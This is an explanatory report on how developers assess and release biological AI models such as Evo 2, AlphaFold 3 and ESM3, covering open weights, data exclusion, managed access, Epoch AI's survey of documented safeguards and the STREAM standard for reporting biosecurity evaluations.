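# Governing publicly released biological AI models: developers' self-assessment and independent verification

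## What biological AI models are and what releasing them means

Biological AI models are trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Scientists use them to predict how biological material behaves or to design new material, and the models already contribute to vaccine development and cancer therapy. They are also dual-use, meaning that the same model can be used for beneficial or harmful purposes. Anyone can download many of them for free.

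Developers of biological AI models mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe to publish, usually without any legal duty to assess this first. Self-assessment includes both the developer's own judgement and that of experts whom the developer chose and worked with. Verification means using evidence the developer does not control to establish whether a specific claim about a model is true. Much of the debate over governing these models is about how far the public can rely on self-assessment without verification.

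### What goes in and what comes out

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* (Shu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how DNA models treat these chains as text. The software splits a sequence into tokens, which may be single letters or short groups of letters. In training, it hides some tokens or shows only the start of a sequence, and the model learns to predict what is missing. The data don't need to be labelled by hand, so developers can train on whole genomes from many species.

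Evo 2 is a prominent DNA model from Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, which worked with the chip maker NVIDIA and several universities. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA and can take in up to a million at once. A user can enter a stretch of DNA and get a score, which researchers use to infer whether a mutation is likely to do damage. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that Evo 2 was over 90% accurate in separating benign from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene associated with breast cancer. The user can also ask the model to generate more DNA. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes an "autocomplete" task in which researchers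 gave earlier Evo models part of a well-known microbial gene and asked them to supply the rest.

Protein models work with sequences of amino acids rather than DNA. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence. *AlphaFold: Five years of impact* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that finding one structure by experiment often took a year or more. ESM-2, another protein model, works more like Evo 2. It treats each amino acid as a word and the whole protein as a sentence, and it was trained on about 65 million proteins, according to *PlasRAG*, a paper on a search tool for bacterial DNA. Other models design proteins. The user specifies a site on a target molecule, and the model proposes a protein that should bind there.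 Only about 2% of human DNA encodes proteins, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, and DNA models also cover the other 98%.

A chatbot that answers biology questions runs on a large language model, a general-purpose model trained mainly on text, and replies in ordinary sentences that draw on what people have already written. A biological AI model instead returns letters, scores or coordinates, which mean little to a layperson but may describe a molecule that nobody has made before. Halstead bases his account of the risk on this contrast in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI. He argues that chatbots might help novices reach knowledge that experts already have, while some biological tools could extend what experts can do. He thought novices were unlikely to succeed with biological tools, which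 require both scientific knowledge and programming, but he expected general-purpose models to narrow that gap by operating the tools for them. He judged such combinations immature at the time, when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were current. Research agents that operate biological tools have since become common enough that surveys of the field treat them as a separate category.

### From a design to an organism

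A model's designs start as text files. To turn them into something physical, a person has to choose which designs to pursue, order the DNA from a company that synthesises it, get that DNA working in a laboratory, and test whether the result behaves as the model predicted. Each step needs skill and equipment. Some synthesis companies, though not all, screen orders to avoid making the DNA of dangerous pathogens.

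In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) call this crossing the "digital-to-physical frontier". They knew of no publicly recorded attempt to use biological design tools for harm. They thought that making and delivering a harmful agent was still technically difficult, and they expected any misuse to come first from well-resourced and competent actors such as state weapons programmes.

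Designs often fail, even when the model's own developers make them. Arc Institute researchers used a fine-tuned Evo 2 to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria and might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Of the 285 designs tested, 16 worked, according to the institute's March 2026 progress report, *Evo 2: One Year Later*. In a separate experiment, they designed stretches of DNA to be more accessible in one type of human cell than in another, and 4 of 24 produced more than a twofold difference.

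A model is thus only one part of what someone would need to cause harm, and it is of little use to a person without a working laboratory. The failure rates are less reassuring than they look, however. A skilled team can keep going through many failures, and Moulange and colleagues warn that better predictions reduce the time, expertise and testing a project needs. How much current models would improve a capable actor's chances of causing harm is disputed.

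### Forms of release

Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a model to improve its predictions. These numbers, called weights or parameters, hold what the model has learned. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them, so that anyone can run the model and change it. The most common way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. Fine-tuning takes far less effort than training a new model because the existing model already captures general patterns.

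A developer can publish some parts of a model and hold back others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, recorded these choices in a 2026 database of 1,196 models released since September 2024. Most are biological AI models, but some are leading general-purpose models.

| What the developer offers | What a user can do with it | Share of models |
|---|---|---|
| Code for running the model | Run it, given the weights | 58% |
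| Training data | Inspect the data or train other models on it | 46% |
| Code for training | Train the model again, given data and computing power | 28% |
| Weights | Run, change and fine-tune the model on private machines | 23% |
| Programming interface (API) only | Send queries to a server that the developer controls, often for a fee | 3.8% |

The shares overlap because one developer may publish several of these things. Some developers also offer a web interface, which lets people use the model without programming. Evo 2 came with one, called Evo Designer, along with its weights, code and training data.

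The 23% figure for open weights is probably too low. Epoch AI had a language model read the scientific papers and record a form of release only where the paper explicitly mentioned it, so weights that a group posted later or announced only on its code page would be missed. Researchers checked all the details by hand for only 72 models. Withholding weights also offers less protection for biological models than for chatbots. Many biological models are small, and another group can retrain them where the code and data are public. Moulange and colleagues estimated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular model for predicting protein structures, would have cost about US$10,000 at 2023 prices.

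AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, was released in several forms within a year. In May 2024 Google DeepMind offered it only as a web server. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet. That November the company released the code and weights for academic use, according to an update to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules*. Anyone could download the code, but the weights required Google's permission. VentureBeat described the arrangement as a middle path between science and commerce. It resembles managed access, in which people can use a model only under conditions matched to its risk, such as an identity check, but the conditions on AlphaFold 3 seem to come more from commercial interest than from fear of misuse.

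### Who builds them

Universities produce most of the models in Epoch AI's database, followed by research institutes and companies. The United States and China together account for the majority. Of the 865 models with data on their makers, 249 came from international collaborations. The database covers published work, so it contains little information about models that drug companies build and keep private.

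Companies developed a much larger share of the 72 models that Epoch AI classed as notable, for reasons such as heavy citation or a prominent developer. General-purpose models, nearly all of them company products, probably explain part of this reversal. A rule written for a few large firms would still miss most developers of biological AI models. Moulange and colleagues compare this situation with the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in 2023, which at first involved only seven AI companies. A regulator of biological models would face academic groups and start-ups in many countries, which often lack the staff or money for compliance. Halstead adds that some could move to another jurisdiction to avoid the rules.

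### What openness is good for

Most of these developers work in a scientific culture that expects them to share their work. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues explained why in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a protest over how AlphaFold 3 was released. They objected that its server allowed only ten predictions a day, too few for other scientists to check the published claims on any scale. The server also did not accept new drug-like molecules, although predictions for such molecules were among the AlphaFold 3 paper's central claims. One signatory had reviewed that paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. AlphaFold 2's code was open, and other groups had adapted it to design proteins and to predict how proteins assemble.

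Free access also helps laboratories that could never pay for the equivalent experiments. Hassabis and colleagues report that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries have used the AlphaFold Protein Database, including over 1 million users in low- and middle-income countries. Two undergraduates in Turkey taught themselves structural biology from online AlphaFold tutorials and then published 15 papers. These figures and examples come from AlphaFold's developer and largely concern a database of finished predictions, which a developer could publish without releasing the model's weights. They therefore show the value of free results more directly than the value of free weights.

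Medical research benefits from both. By Hassabis and colleagues' count, over 30% of AlphaFold-related research aims to understand disease better. The model also helped to reveal the structure of the central protein in "bad cholesterol", which drug designers had long wanted to see. Evo 2 shows the benefits of open weights more clearly. Within a year, one outside team had applied it to the genetics of Alzheimer's disease, and another had condensed it into a version that needs a small fraction of the time and memory. Other researchers compared Evo 2 with rival models and tried to outperform it. Open weights also let outsiders test a developer's safety claims, which is much harder through a server that the developer can limit or switch off.

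### Why publication is final

When a developer offers a model through a web interface or an API, the model stays on the developer's server, so the developer can see what people ask for, refuse some requests and withdraw the service. Once others have copied a file of published weights, the developer cannot recall it, and nobody can observe what a user does with it on a private machine. Open-weight models "come with no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), once weights are released, risks spread irreversibly across borders, and users can remove safeguards, the measures meant to reduce misuse, relatively easily. Both documents discuss open-weight AI in general, but the weights of a biological model are just as easy to copy.

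About a year after Evo 2's release, Arc Institute counted over 88,000 downloads from the code-sharing site GitHub and over 100,000 from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. There were also 380 "forks", copies of the code that others can develop separately, and more than 48,000 downloads of the training data. One laboratory may account for many downloads, so these figures don't show how many people use the model. But the model would remain in circulation even if Arc removed every file.

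Other people can build new models from a released one. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database, 253 are fine-tuned versions of an existing model, and 58 of those are built on ESM-2. Arc's chief technology officer, Dave Burke, likened Evo 2 to the kernel of an operating system, on which other people build their own applications. A developer who publishes a model therefore also makes possible future models built by people it doesn't know. Epoch AI notes that fine-tuning can also restore abilities that a developer deliberately left out.

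Developers have to address misuse before they publish a model's weights. A risk assessment is a documented analysis, made before release, of who could misuse a model, how, and with what result. A capability evaluation tests whether the model can perform a task that matters for misuse. If either raises concern, the developer can choose managed access instead of open weights, or use data exclusion, which means leaving selected data, such as sequences of viruses that infect humans, out of training. The developer can also invite an external evaluation, which is a test or rating by people who neither built the model nor depend on its release.

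## How developers assess their own models before release

No rule sets out how developers should assess a biological AI model before publishing it, but those who do assess their models tend to take similar steps. They consider how someone could misuse the model, test it for relevant abilities, choose safeguards, decide how to release it, and write a safety statement for readers. The order varies. For example, a team that wants to leave dangerous data out of training must decide this before it has a model to test.

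Evo 2 is a useful case because its developers published both their reasoning and their test results. They did so in a February 2025 preprint, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, about a year before *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version.

### Imagining misuse

Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security. They argue that risk depends on what a model can do and on how likely someone is to succeed in causing harm with it. To judge that likelihood, assessors need to know how biological weapons programmes work and where they get stuck, which other resources an attacker could combine with the model, and what different attackers want and can do. They write that many developers have neither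 access to people with this knowledge nor the means to pay for such an assessment.

After Evo 1 came out, ten experts wrote about its risks in *AI and biosecurity: The need for governance*, published in *Science* in 2024. The Evo 2 preprint, by Brixi and colleagues, cites this paper for the concern that many kinds of people might use open models in unexpected ways, leading to accidents or misuse. Three of the ten experts, Jaspreet Pannu, Madelena Ng and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, then joined the Evo 2 project. With Steven Dillmann, they "conducted the safety, security, and ethics investigation", according to the preprint's author contributions. All four co-authored the preprint and worked at Stanford University, as did Brian Hie, one of the project's leaders.

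This let the experts give advice before release, when changes were still possible. It also made them co-authors of the paper that announced the model, which gave them a stake in its success. Their work is therefore self-assessment and not external evaluation. They may still have been rigorous. None of the four declared a competing interest, and three had argued publicly that such models need governance, but readers cannot verify their independence.

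*Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025), a collection of developers' safety statements, quotes Google DeepMind as having engaged with "more than 50 domain experts" on AlphaFold 3, in addition to specialist third parties. The company chose these advisers itself. Their number suggests real effort, but it doesn't show how many had doubts or whether anyone's advice changed the release.

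### Testing for capabilities of concern

Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi, so the exclusion covers viruses of people, livestock and crops. The biosecurity tests that followed were fairly narrow. They checked whether the exclusion had made the model perform poorly on these viruses.

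In one test, Brixi and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a sequence badly. Perplexity was consistently higher for sequences from viruses on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins than for those from non-pathogenic viruses and viruses that infect microbes such as bacteria.

The developers also tested whether the model could predict how mutations affect the proteins of viruses that infect humans. They compared its scores with 18 sets of laboratory measurements and found no correlation. They then tried red teaming, which means deliberately prompting a model to do what it shouldn't. They gave the model part of a viral protein, had it generate a continuation, and compared the results with random sequences. They concluded that the "generations were effectively random in this domain".

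The mutation test is the most convincing of these. The model's scores for bacterial and human proteins were competitive with those of leading protein models, so general weakness can't explain its failure on viral proteins.

The team also tested Evo 2 for fairness. Most models that predict the effects of mutations tend to rate genetic variants from people of non-European ancestry as more harmful. Evo 2 had about as much of this bias as other methods that don't use human population data.

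The biosecurity results have limits. The mutation and red-teaming tests used viruses that infect humans, so the evidence on animal and plant viruses comes mainly from perplexity. None of the tests covered disease-causing bacteria. The team also tested the model as released, although anyone who downloads the weights can train it further. The developers warned that further training for a specific task "may circumvent this risk mitigation measure and should be approached with caution", but they reported no test of how well the exclusion would hold up after such training.

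They nevertheless called their work "one of the most comprehensive evaluative efforts" to date. That may well be true, but they also note that few empirical risk assessments of biological models exist, so an assessment could rank among the most comprehensive without being thorough.

### Choosing safeguards

The team had already excluded these viruses from Evo 1's training data, and it reused that dataset in full for Evo 2. There was no Evo 2 to test when the team made this choice, so it relied on the plausible idea that a model that has never seen these genomes should have trouble predicting or designing them. Later tests supported this idea for Evo 2 as released.

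Data exclusion also prevents some beneficial uses. A model that cannot predict how a mutation changes a human virus cannot help scientists who need this information for vaccine research.

Data exclusion can start earlier, with the people who supply the data. Carter and Butchello interviewed a small foundation that shares datasets for training biological models. The foundation checks these datasets by hand and removes sequences that match known pathogens or toxins. The exclusion then applies to every model trained on the data, whether or not its developers have thought about misuse.

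EvolutionaryScale, which developed the protein model ESM3, combined data exclusion with limits on access. It has kept private the weights of the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. Users can query ESM3 through an API, but the company openly provides only a smaller version, ESM3-open, for academic research. Before training ESM3-open, it removed viral and toxin sequences of concern from the data. If this filter proved weak, the damage would be limited to the smaller model.

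Google DeepMind's web server for AlphaFold 3 has a filter that blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. The company can update the filter when new concerns arise, without retraining the model. But the filter doesn't cover academic users who obtain the weights and run the model on their own machines. For those users, the company has to rely on its decisions about who receives the weights.

Evo 2's main safeguard is in its training data, AlphaFold 3's is on the server, and ESM3 has some of each. Each developer chose where to put its safeguards, and only those in the training data carry over when someone copies the weights.

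### Deciding on the form of release

Evo 2's developers defended releasing everything by arguing that open models let researchers "interrogate, reproduce, and build upon AI advances", and they acknowledged that such models could also lead to accidents or misuse. The preprint does not compare full release with a more limited option, such as offering only the web interface. Its list of author contributions shows who wrote the code, ran the tests and drafted the text, but not who decided on the release.

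Full openness did have one advantage for safety. Because the training data are public, anyone with the right skills can check whether the excluded viruses are really missing. Outsiders cannot do this when a developer keeps its training data private.

The weights became public with the preprint in February 2025, and the *Nature* version appeared in March 2026, so *Nature*'s reviewers could ask for better tests or more careful wording but could not influence the release. ScienceBlog's *DNA Has a Language* reports that the published version still describes the red-teaming results as "effectively random", and that the developers acknowledge that safety work needs to continue as such models improve. The article's author regards the release as a wager that the benefits of open science outweigh the risks.

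The developers also learned more about the model after releasing it. The abstract of the *Nature* version of *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* mentions DNA designs that worked as predicted in laboratory experiments. Carter and Butchello treat laboratory success as a possible reason to place a model at a higher risk level, but a self-assessment made before release can't include results obtained later.

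Carter and Butchello's guidance might have led to a different form of release for Evo 2. Their example for the second-lowest of four risk levels is a model trained on large amounts of diverse protein or genome data that works across many domains of life but has not been validated in the laboratory. Evo 2 fit this description quite closely at the time of the preprint. They would give the full version of such a model only to identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation. But they don't rate Evo 2 itself, and its developers could argue that data exclusion puts it at the lowest level.

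Carter and Butchello's example of the lowest level is a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules, which is close to what AlphaFold 3 does. Yet Google limits access to AlphaFold 3, while anyone can download Evo 2. Shiying. H and ptnhean would probably place AlphaFold 3 higher, since they list it as a tool that can also design proteins and predict properties of pathogens. Even so, how a model is released seems to depend on much more than risk.

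In Carter and Butchello's interviews, biosecurity was also often "only one consideration among many", next to commercial interests, licensing agreements and norms on sharing data. Most scientific journals and many funders require researchers to make their data and tools openly available, and several interviewees had negotiated with publishers over what they could hold back. Restricting a model may therefore make it harder for an academic team to publish, but more profitable for a company.

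### Writing the safety statement

The developers' central safety claim in the Evo 2 preprint is that they "aimed to ensure" that the model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". This is a statement of intent, and it covers only human viruses. They add that excluding certain viral genomes from the training data weakened the model's performance on pathogenic human viruses, which their tests support. They don't claim that Evo 2 is safe in general.

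In February 2025, an Arc Institute announcement suggested a much broader safeguard than the developers had built. The institute wrote that the scientists had excluded "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms". Many pathogens are bacteria, but the preprint describes no exclusion of bacteria, and several of the bacteria on which the developers tested the model's predictions cause disease in people. The institute also wrote that the team had "ensured that the model would not return productive answers" to queries about these pathogens, but the published tests covered only viruses.

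NVIDIA, which helped develop the model, summarized its safety in a comparison table as "Viruses of Eukaryotes excluded". This is accurate but omits the warning about further training. *Evo 2 marks first year*, a news item from the British charity Progress Educational Trust, describes the exclusion as covering viruses that infect humans, which is narrower than what the developers did. These differences may be unintentional, but anyone who wants to hold a developer accountable for its claims has to choose which version to use, and the technical paper is the most precise.

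A safety statement can also be an argument that a model needs no special safeguards. In *Protein Set Transformer*, Martin, Gitter and Anantharaman (2025) present a model that treats a virus's genome as a set of proteins. Researchers can use it to find out which viruses are related and what their proteins might do. The authors argue that the model poses little risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans.

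Most of the viruses in the collection came from environmental sources, especially the sea, and most of those with a known or predictable host infect bacteria. The developers evidently didn't build the model to study human disease, and good average results on this collection don't mean that it performs well on human viruses.

But the model was trained on 103,589 viruses, and 0.2% of that is still about 200. Whether 200 genomes are enough to be useful depends on how much the model can carry over from other viruses. Martin and colleagues designed it to carry over a lot. They tuned some versions for all the major groups of viruses, not just the most common one, and report that the model is highly sensitive to distant relationships.

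The percentage also omits what the Protein Set Transformer gets from ESM-2, an existing protein model whose output it takes as input. Whatever ESM-2 learned about the proteins of human viruses is available to the new model, but the percentage covers only the viruses used in the new model's own training.

Martin and colleagues may well be right that the risk is low, but the 0.2% figure is weak evidence for it. They could get better evidence by comparing the model's performance on human viruses with its performance on others, much as Evo 2's developers did. A better argument for low risk is that the model returns numerical descriptions for comparing and classifying viruses and doesn't write new sequences.

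### The Responsible AI x Biodesign commitments

Evo 2's developers describe their assessment as aligned with the Responsible AI x Biodesign commitments, which protein design scientists published in March 2024. More than 90 scientists signed at first, and others joined later. The signatories included Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and David Baker, who shared the chemistry prize later that year for his work on protein design.

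The signatories promised to do research that benefits society, to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, and to help identify and reduce the risks of AI systems in their field. Their most concrete promise was to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders.

The commitments are voluntary. No organisation checks whether signatories keep them, and there is no penalty for breaking them. An outsider could check the promise about DNA by looking at a laboratory's invoices. The promise to reduce risks is much harder to check because it doesn't specify which tests a developer should run, what result should stop a release, or who should decide. A team that spent an afternoon discussing misuse could therefore say it had kept the promise, as could Evo 2's team.

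The commitments may still have had some effect. They were written for protein design, and Evo 2 is a DNA model, so its developers could have ignored them, but they cited the commitments as a reason for assessing the model before release. It is hard to tell how much difference the commitments made, because the team had already excluded the same viruses from Evo 1 and had since heard from experts who were worried about it.

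### What help developers have

A developer who wants to keep such a promise has little guidance. Carter and Butchello held six interviews with developers and funders who had introduced or considered managed access. The interviewees believed that their models, databases or other resources could pose some risk, but many had reached this view "on an ad hoc basis and with limited guidance". Carter and Butchello conclude that developers need systematic ways to assess risk, weigh it against the benefits of open sharing, and identify the parts of a dataset that might require control.

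Six interviews are too few to show how common the problem is. But the interviewees had already thought about restricting access, so they were probably more aware of biosecurity than most developers. Those who have never considered restricting access are unlikely to be better prepared. Some well-resourced companies, nonprofits and government laboratories have assessed their own models, but Carter and Butchello found these assessments too specific to be much use to anyone else.

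Some guidance comes from laboratory research. The US National Academies have published a list of seven kinds of experiment that call for extra caution, and the Netherlands Biosecurity Office has a checklist. Both help people recognise dangerous research, but they cover experiments, so a modeller has to work out what they imply for software that makes predictions about many organisms at once.

Guidance for biological AI models is more recent. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the research institute RAND Europe published a detailed rubric for judging whether a model has abilities that matter for misuse. Carter and Butchello call it a helpful starting point and have adapted it for developers who lack the resources for a full risk assessment. They list ways in which someone might misuse each of eight types of model and ask developers to consider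 how far these apply. Developers are then asked to consider a higher risk level if the model was trained on new laboratory data, can produce designs unlike anything known, or works across a wide range of organisms.

Developers can also draw on a collection by Shiying. H and ptnhean of between 10 and 20 examples of safety statements and practices, intended partly for developers who know that their models are dual-use but aren't sure how to discuss it. It sorts the examples by what each developer did, such as consulting experts, filtering training data or publishing test results. The collection could show a small team what is possible, but it could also help a team write a respectable statement without doing the underlying safety work.

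In 2026 RAND added a tool for scoring the risk of biological AI models. A common score makes models easier to compare and makes it harder for developers to skip awkward questions. But if developers score their own models, the accuracy of the result is limited by how much they know about what those models can do.

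## What developers' published records show

Few developers of biological AI models have published anything comparable to Evo 2's test results. The best evidence for this is Epoch AI's 2026 database, which covers risk management as well as forms of release. The database draws on developers' own papers, so it may miss work they did not document.

### How Epoch AI built its count

Epoch AI searched two academic databases and a chemistry preprint server for papers introducing AI models in biology, and found about 34,000 candidates. It sought models in nine categories, ranging from protein engineering to AI agents that carry out research, and added frontier general-purpose models, the most advanced models behind chatbots.

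Epoch AI used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to label each paper "yes", "no" or "maybe" for relevance based on its title and abstract. It kept the maybes because it thought losing a relevant paper was worse than screening an irrelevant one. It then used a language model to screen the full texts. Software couldn't retrieve 643 of these papers. Staff downloaded 478 by hand and left out the rest, which they would have had to buy individually. The final database has 1,196 models.

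Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, extracted the details of each model and had to support them with word-for-word quotes. Researchers then reviewed the 72 notable models in full and checked every other entry with a reported safeguard. They would probably have caught any safeguard that the software reported by mistake, but they didn't check the remaining entries for safeguards it had missed, so the count of safeguards is more likely to be too low than too high.

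Epoch AI's definitions were fairly strict. A risk assessment had to be a formal process before the decision to release, such as a documented analysis or a consultation with biosecurity experts. A capability evaluation, which Epoch AI calls a "risk-related evaluation", had to test for misuse, so ordinary accuracy tests didn't count. A safeguard had to be a concrete measure, such as an output filter, restricted access or data exclusion. If developers wrote only that they had considered the risks and that the benefits were greater, Epoch AI recorded no safeguard and no assessment.

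The software's instructions listed several kinds of safeguard but not access restrictions, so the software may have missed a little-known model whose only protection was a check on its users.

### How many models have a record

The percentages below are Epoch AI's. The numbers of models are arithmetic from its rounded figures and may be off by one or two.

| What the developers documented | Share of all models | Approximate number | Frontier general-purpose models | All other models |
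|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 2.5% | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Risk-related evaluation | 2.3% | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| Any safeguard | 3.2% | 38 | 21 | 17 |

The database seems to contain only about 22 frontier general-purpose models, yet they account for more than half of every row of the table. Epoch AI calls risk management before release standard practice for this group. Among the other models, about 1 in 100 has a documented risk assessment. Even the 12 in the table aren't all strictly biological AI models, since Epoch AI's examples include Google's AI Co-Scientist, a research assistant built on a general-purpose model.

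Epoch AI also reports that 95% of frontier general-purpose models have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of other models. The 1.4% must refer to all of the roughly 1,170 models outside the frontier group, although Epoch AI's summary is ambiguous because it gives the number after a figure for notable models. Only about 50 models outside the frontier group are notable, and 1.4% of 50 is less than one model, yet Epoch AI names two of them that have safeguards, Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3.

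The two groups also use different safeguards. Nearly all the frontier models with safeguards filter requests or answers during use, and 62% restrict access. Of the 17 or so other models with safeguards, only about one uses such filtering. About 11 use safety techniques applied after training, such as teaching the model to refuse certain requests, and about six were trained on filtered data, as Evo 2 was.

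### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI's survey counts an unpublished risk assessment as no assessment. Shiying. H and ptnhean's collection of safety statements lists AlphaFold 3's developers as having evaluated the model for dual-use risk, but doesn't give them its separate label for developers who publish their tests or results. Epoch AI ignored general safety claims that didn't describe specific tests, so its method could easily miss work of this kind. Drug companies that keep their models private may also do assessments without publishing them. The survey therefore shows that the papers of 97% of developers give outsiders nothing to check, but it can't show that those developers ignored the risks.

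Many of the models may need little assessment. About half of those in Epoch AI's database are for protein engineering or for designing small molecules, often as drugs. Models that predict the properties of pathogens are a smaller category but matter more for biosecurity. Of the 1,009 models with information on training data, 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Missing assessments for these 38 would be more worrying than missing assessments for a thousand drug-design models, but Epoch AI's published figures don't separate the two groups. The Global Risk Index, which rates selected biological tools by their potential for misuse, is more useful for examining the riskier models.

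Some developers do explain why they think safeguards are unnecessary, but often very briefly. Machine-learning conferences may ask authors to complete a checklist that includes a question on safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse. Authors can answer "N/A" if their paper poses no such risk. *C3P* (2026), which presents a model of how bacteria regulate their genes, answers "N/A" with a one-sentence justification: "Our data and models do not have a high risk for misuse." This sentence does not explain how the authors reached that conclusion.

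*Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) gives a better reason for the same answer. The model analyses gene activity in individual cells and doesn't design biological sequences, which a reader can confirm from the paper. *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* (2026) gives a less convincing reason. Its authors argue that they release no new pretrained model, since their method works with existing tools, and that they tested their designs only on a computer. But the method is meant to make those tools better at designing biological molecules, and the answer doesn't address whether it also makes misuse easier. The authors promise that any released code will carry a notice that designs need expert review and biosafety screening.

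None of the three answers would count under Epoch AI's rules. That is reasonable for a survey of documented actions, but it puts a harmless model whose developers gave a sound explanation in the same group as a risky model whose developers never considered misuse.

The count of safeguards, by contrast, may overstate how well models are protected, because Epoch AI didn't test the safeguards and any that don't work are still counted. Even for frontier general-purpose models, which have had far more attention, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between models.

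Readers can't easily check the count either, because Epoch AI published the database without its information on safeguards, which researchers with a legitimate interest can request by email. The software also recorded whether each evaluation was internal or external, and whether each paper acknowledged a risk of misuse, but Epoch AI's report doesn't give those totals. They would have shown how often outsiders took part, and how many developers saw a risk but reported doing nothing about it.

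### An earlier count

Epoch AI had published a smaller dataset a year earlier. In *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov reported that fewer than 3% of over 360 biological models had any safeguards. The most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards.

Documented safeguards were rare in both datasets, but the figures don't establish whether they became more or less common. The earlier share, fewer than 3% of 360 models, is below the 3.2% from 2026 but above the 1.4% for models outside the frontier group. The earlier dataset gave priority to recent models that stood out for capability, scale or scientific impact, while the later one tried to include many obscure models. Villalobos and Atanasov also counted risk evaluations as safeguards, whereas Epoch AI reported them separately in 2026. Finally, fewer than 3% of 360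 is only about ten models, so a handful of different decisions about what to include would change the result.

### What a good record contains

Knowing that a developer ran a test is of limited use without knowing what the test was and how the developer interpreted it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting this information. They wrote it for general-purpose models and for chemical and biological misuse benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

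STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Who might misuse the model and how, which scores would suggest or rule out a dangerous ability, and an example question |
| Test construction and grading | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answers, who or what graded the responses, and how reliable the grading was |
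| Elicitation | Which version of the model was tested, which safeguards were switched on, and what the testers did to get its best performance |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts did on the same test, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and the evidence for it, what would have changed it, expected near-term progress, the time allowed before release, and any disagreements |

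A developer earns one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and otherwise nothing. For example, a developer gets half credit for stating whether a test result is strong evidence that a model has or lacks an ability. For full credit, the developer must state which scores would count as evidence, why it chose them, and whether it chose them before running the test. The timing matters because a developer that picks the threshold afterwards can pick one that the model passes.

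McCaslin and colleagues wanted readers to have the evidence in one place, so all the information must be in one document. If the human scores for a benchmark appear only in the paper that introduced it, the developer gets no credit for them. The team also tried to word the criteria so that a vague answer wouldn't earn points.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to company reports on three general-purpose models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually scored each test independently, and all three authors then settled any disagreements. They also gave the companies a chance to object.

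The analysts used 23 criteria, apparently because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Eight of the 23 were met in full by at least one report, another 8 only in part, and 7 by none. The count for any single test was lower, because each company left out different things. Google DeepMind met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to any one test, and Anthropic at most 11 of 23. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

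None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the specific conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion. Google DeepMind also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a moderate improvement. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model outscored the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

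OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier version had not shown.

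These reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available. All three authors had also helped write the standard, so they weren't neutral judges of whether its criteria matter. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. A more recent example is the 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by SecureBio, an outside evaluator with two staff members among STREAM's authors. It specifies that SecureBio tested two pre-release versions over one week in April with filtering of biological content switched off, and that the model beat all the human expert scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests.

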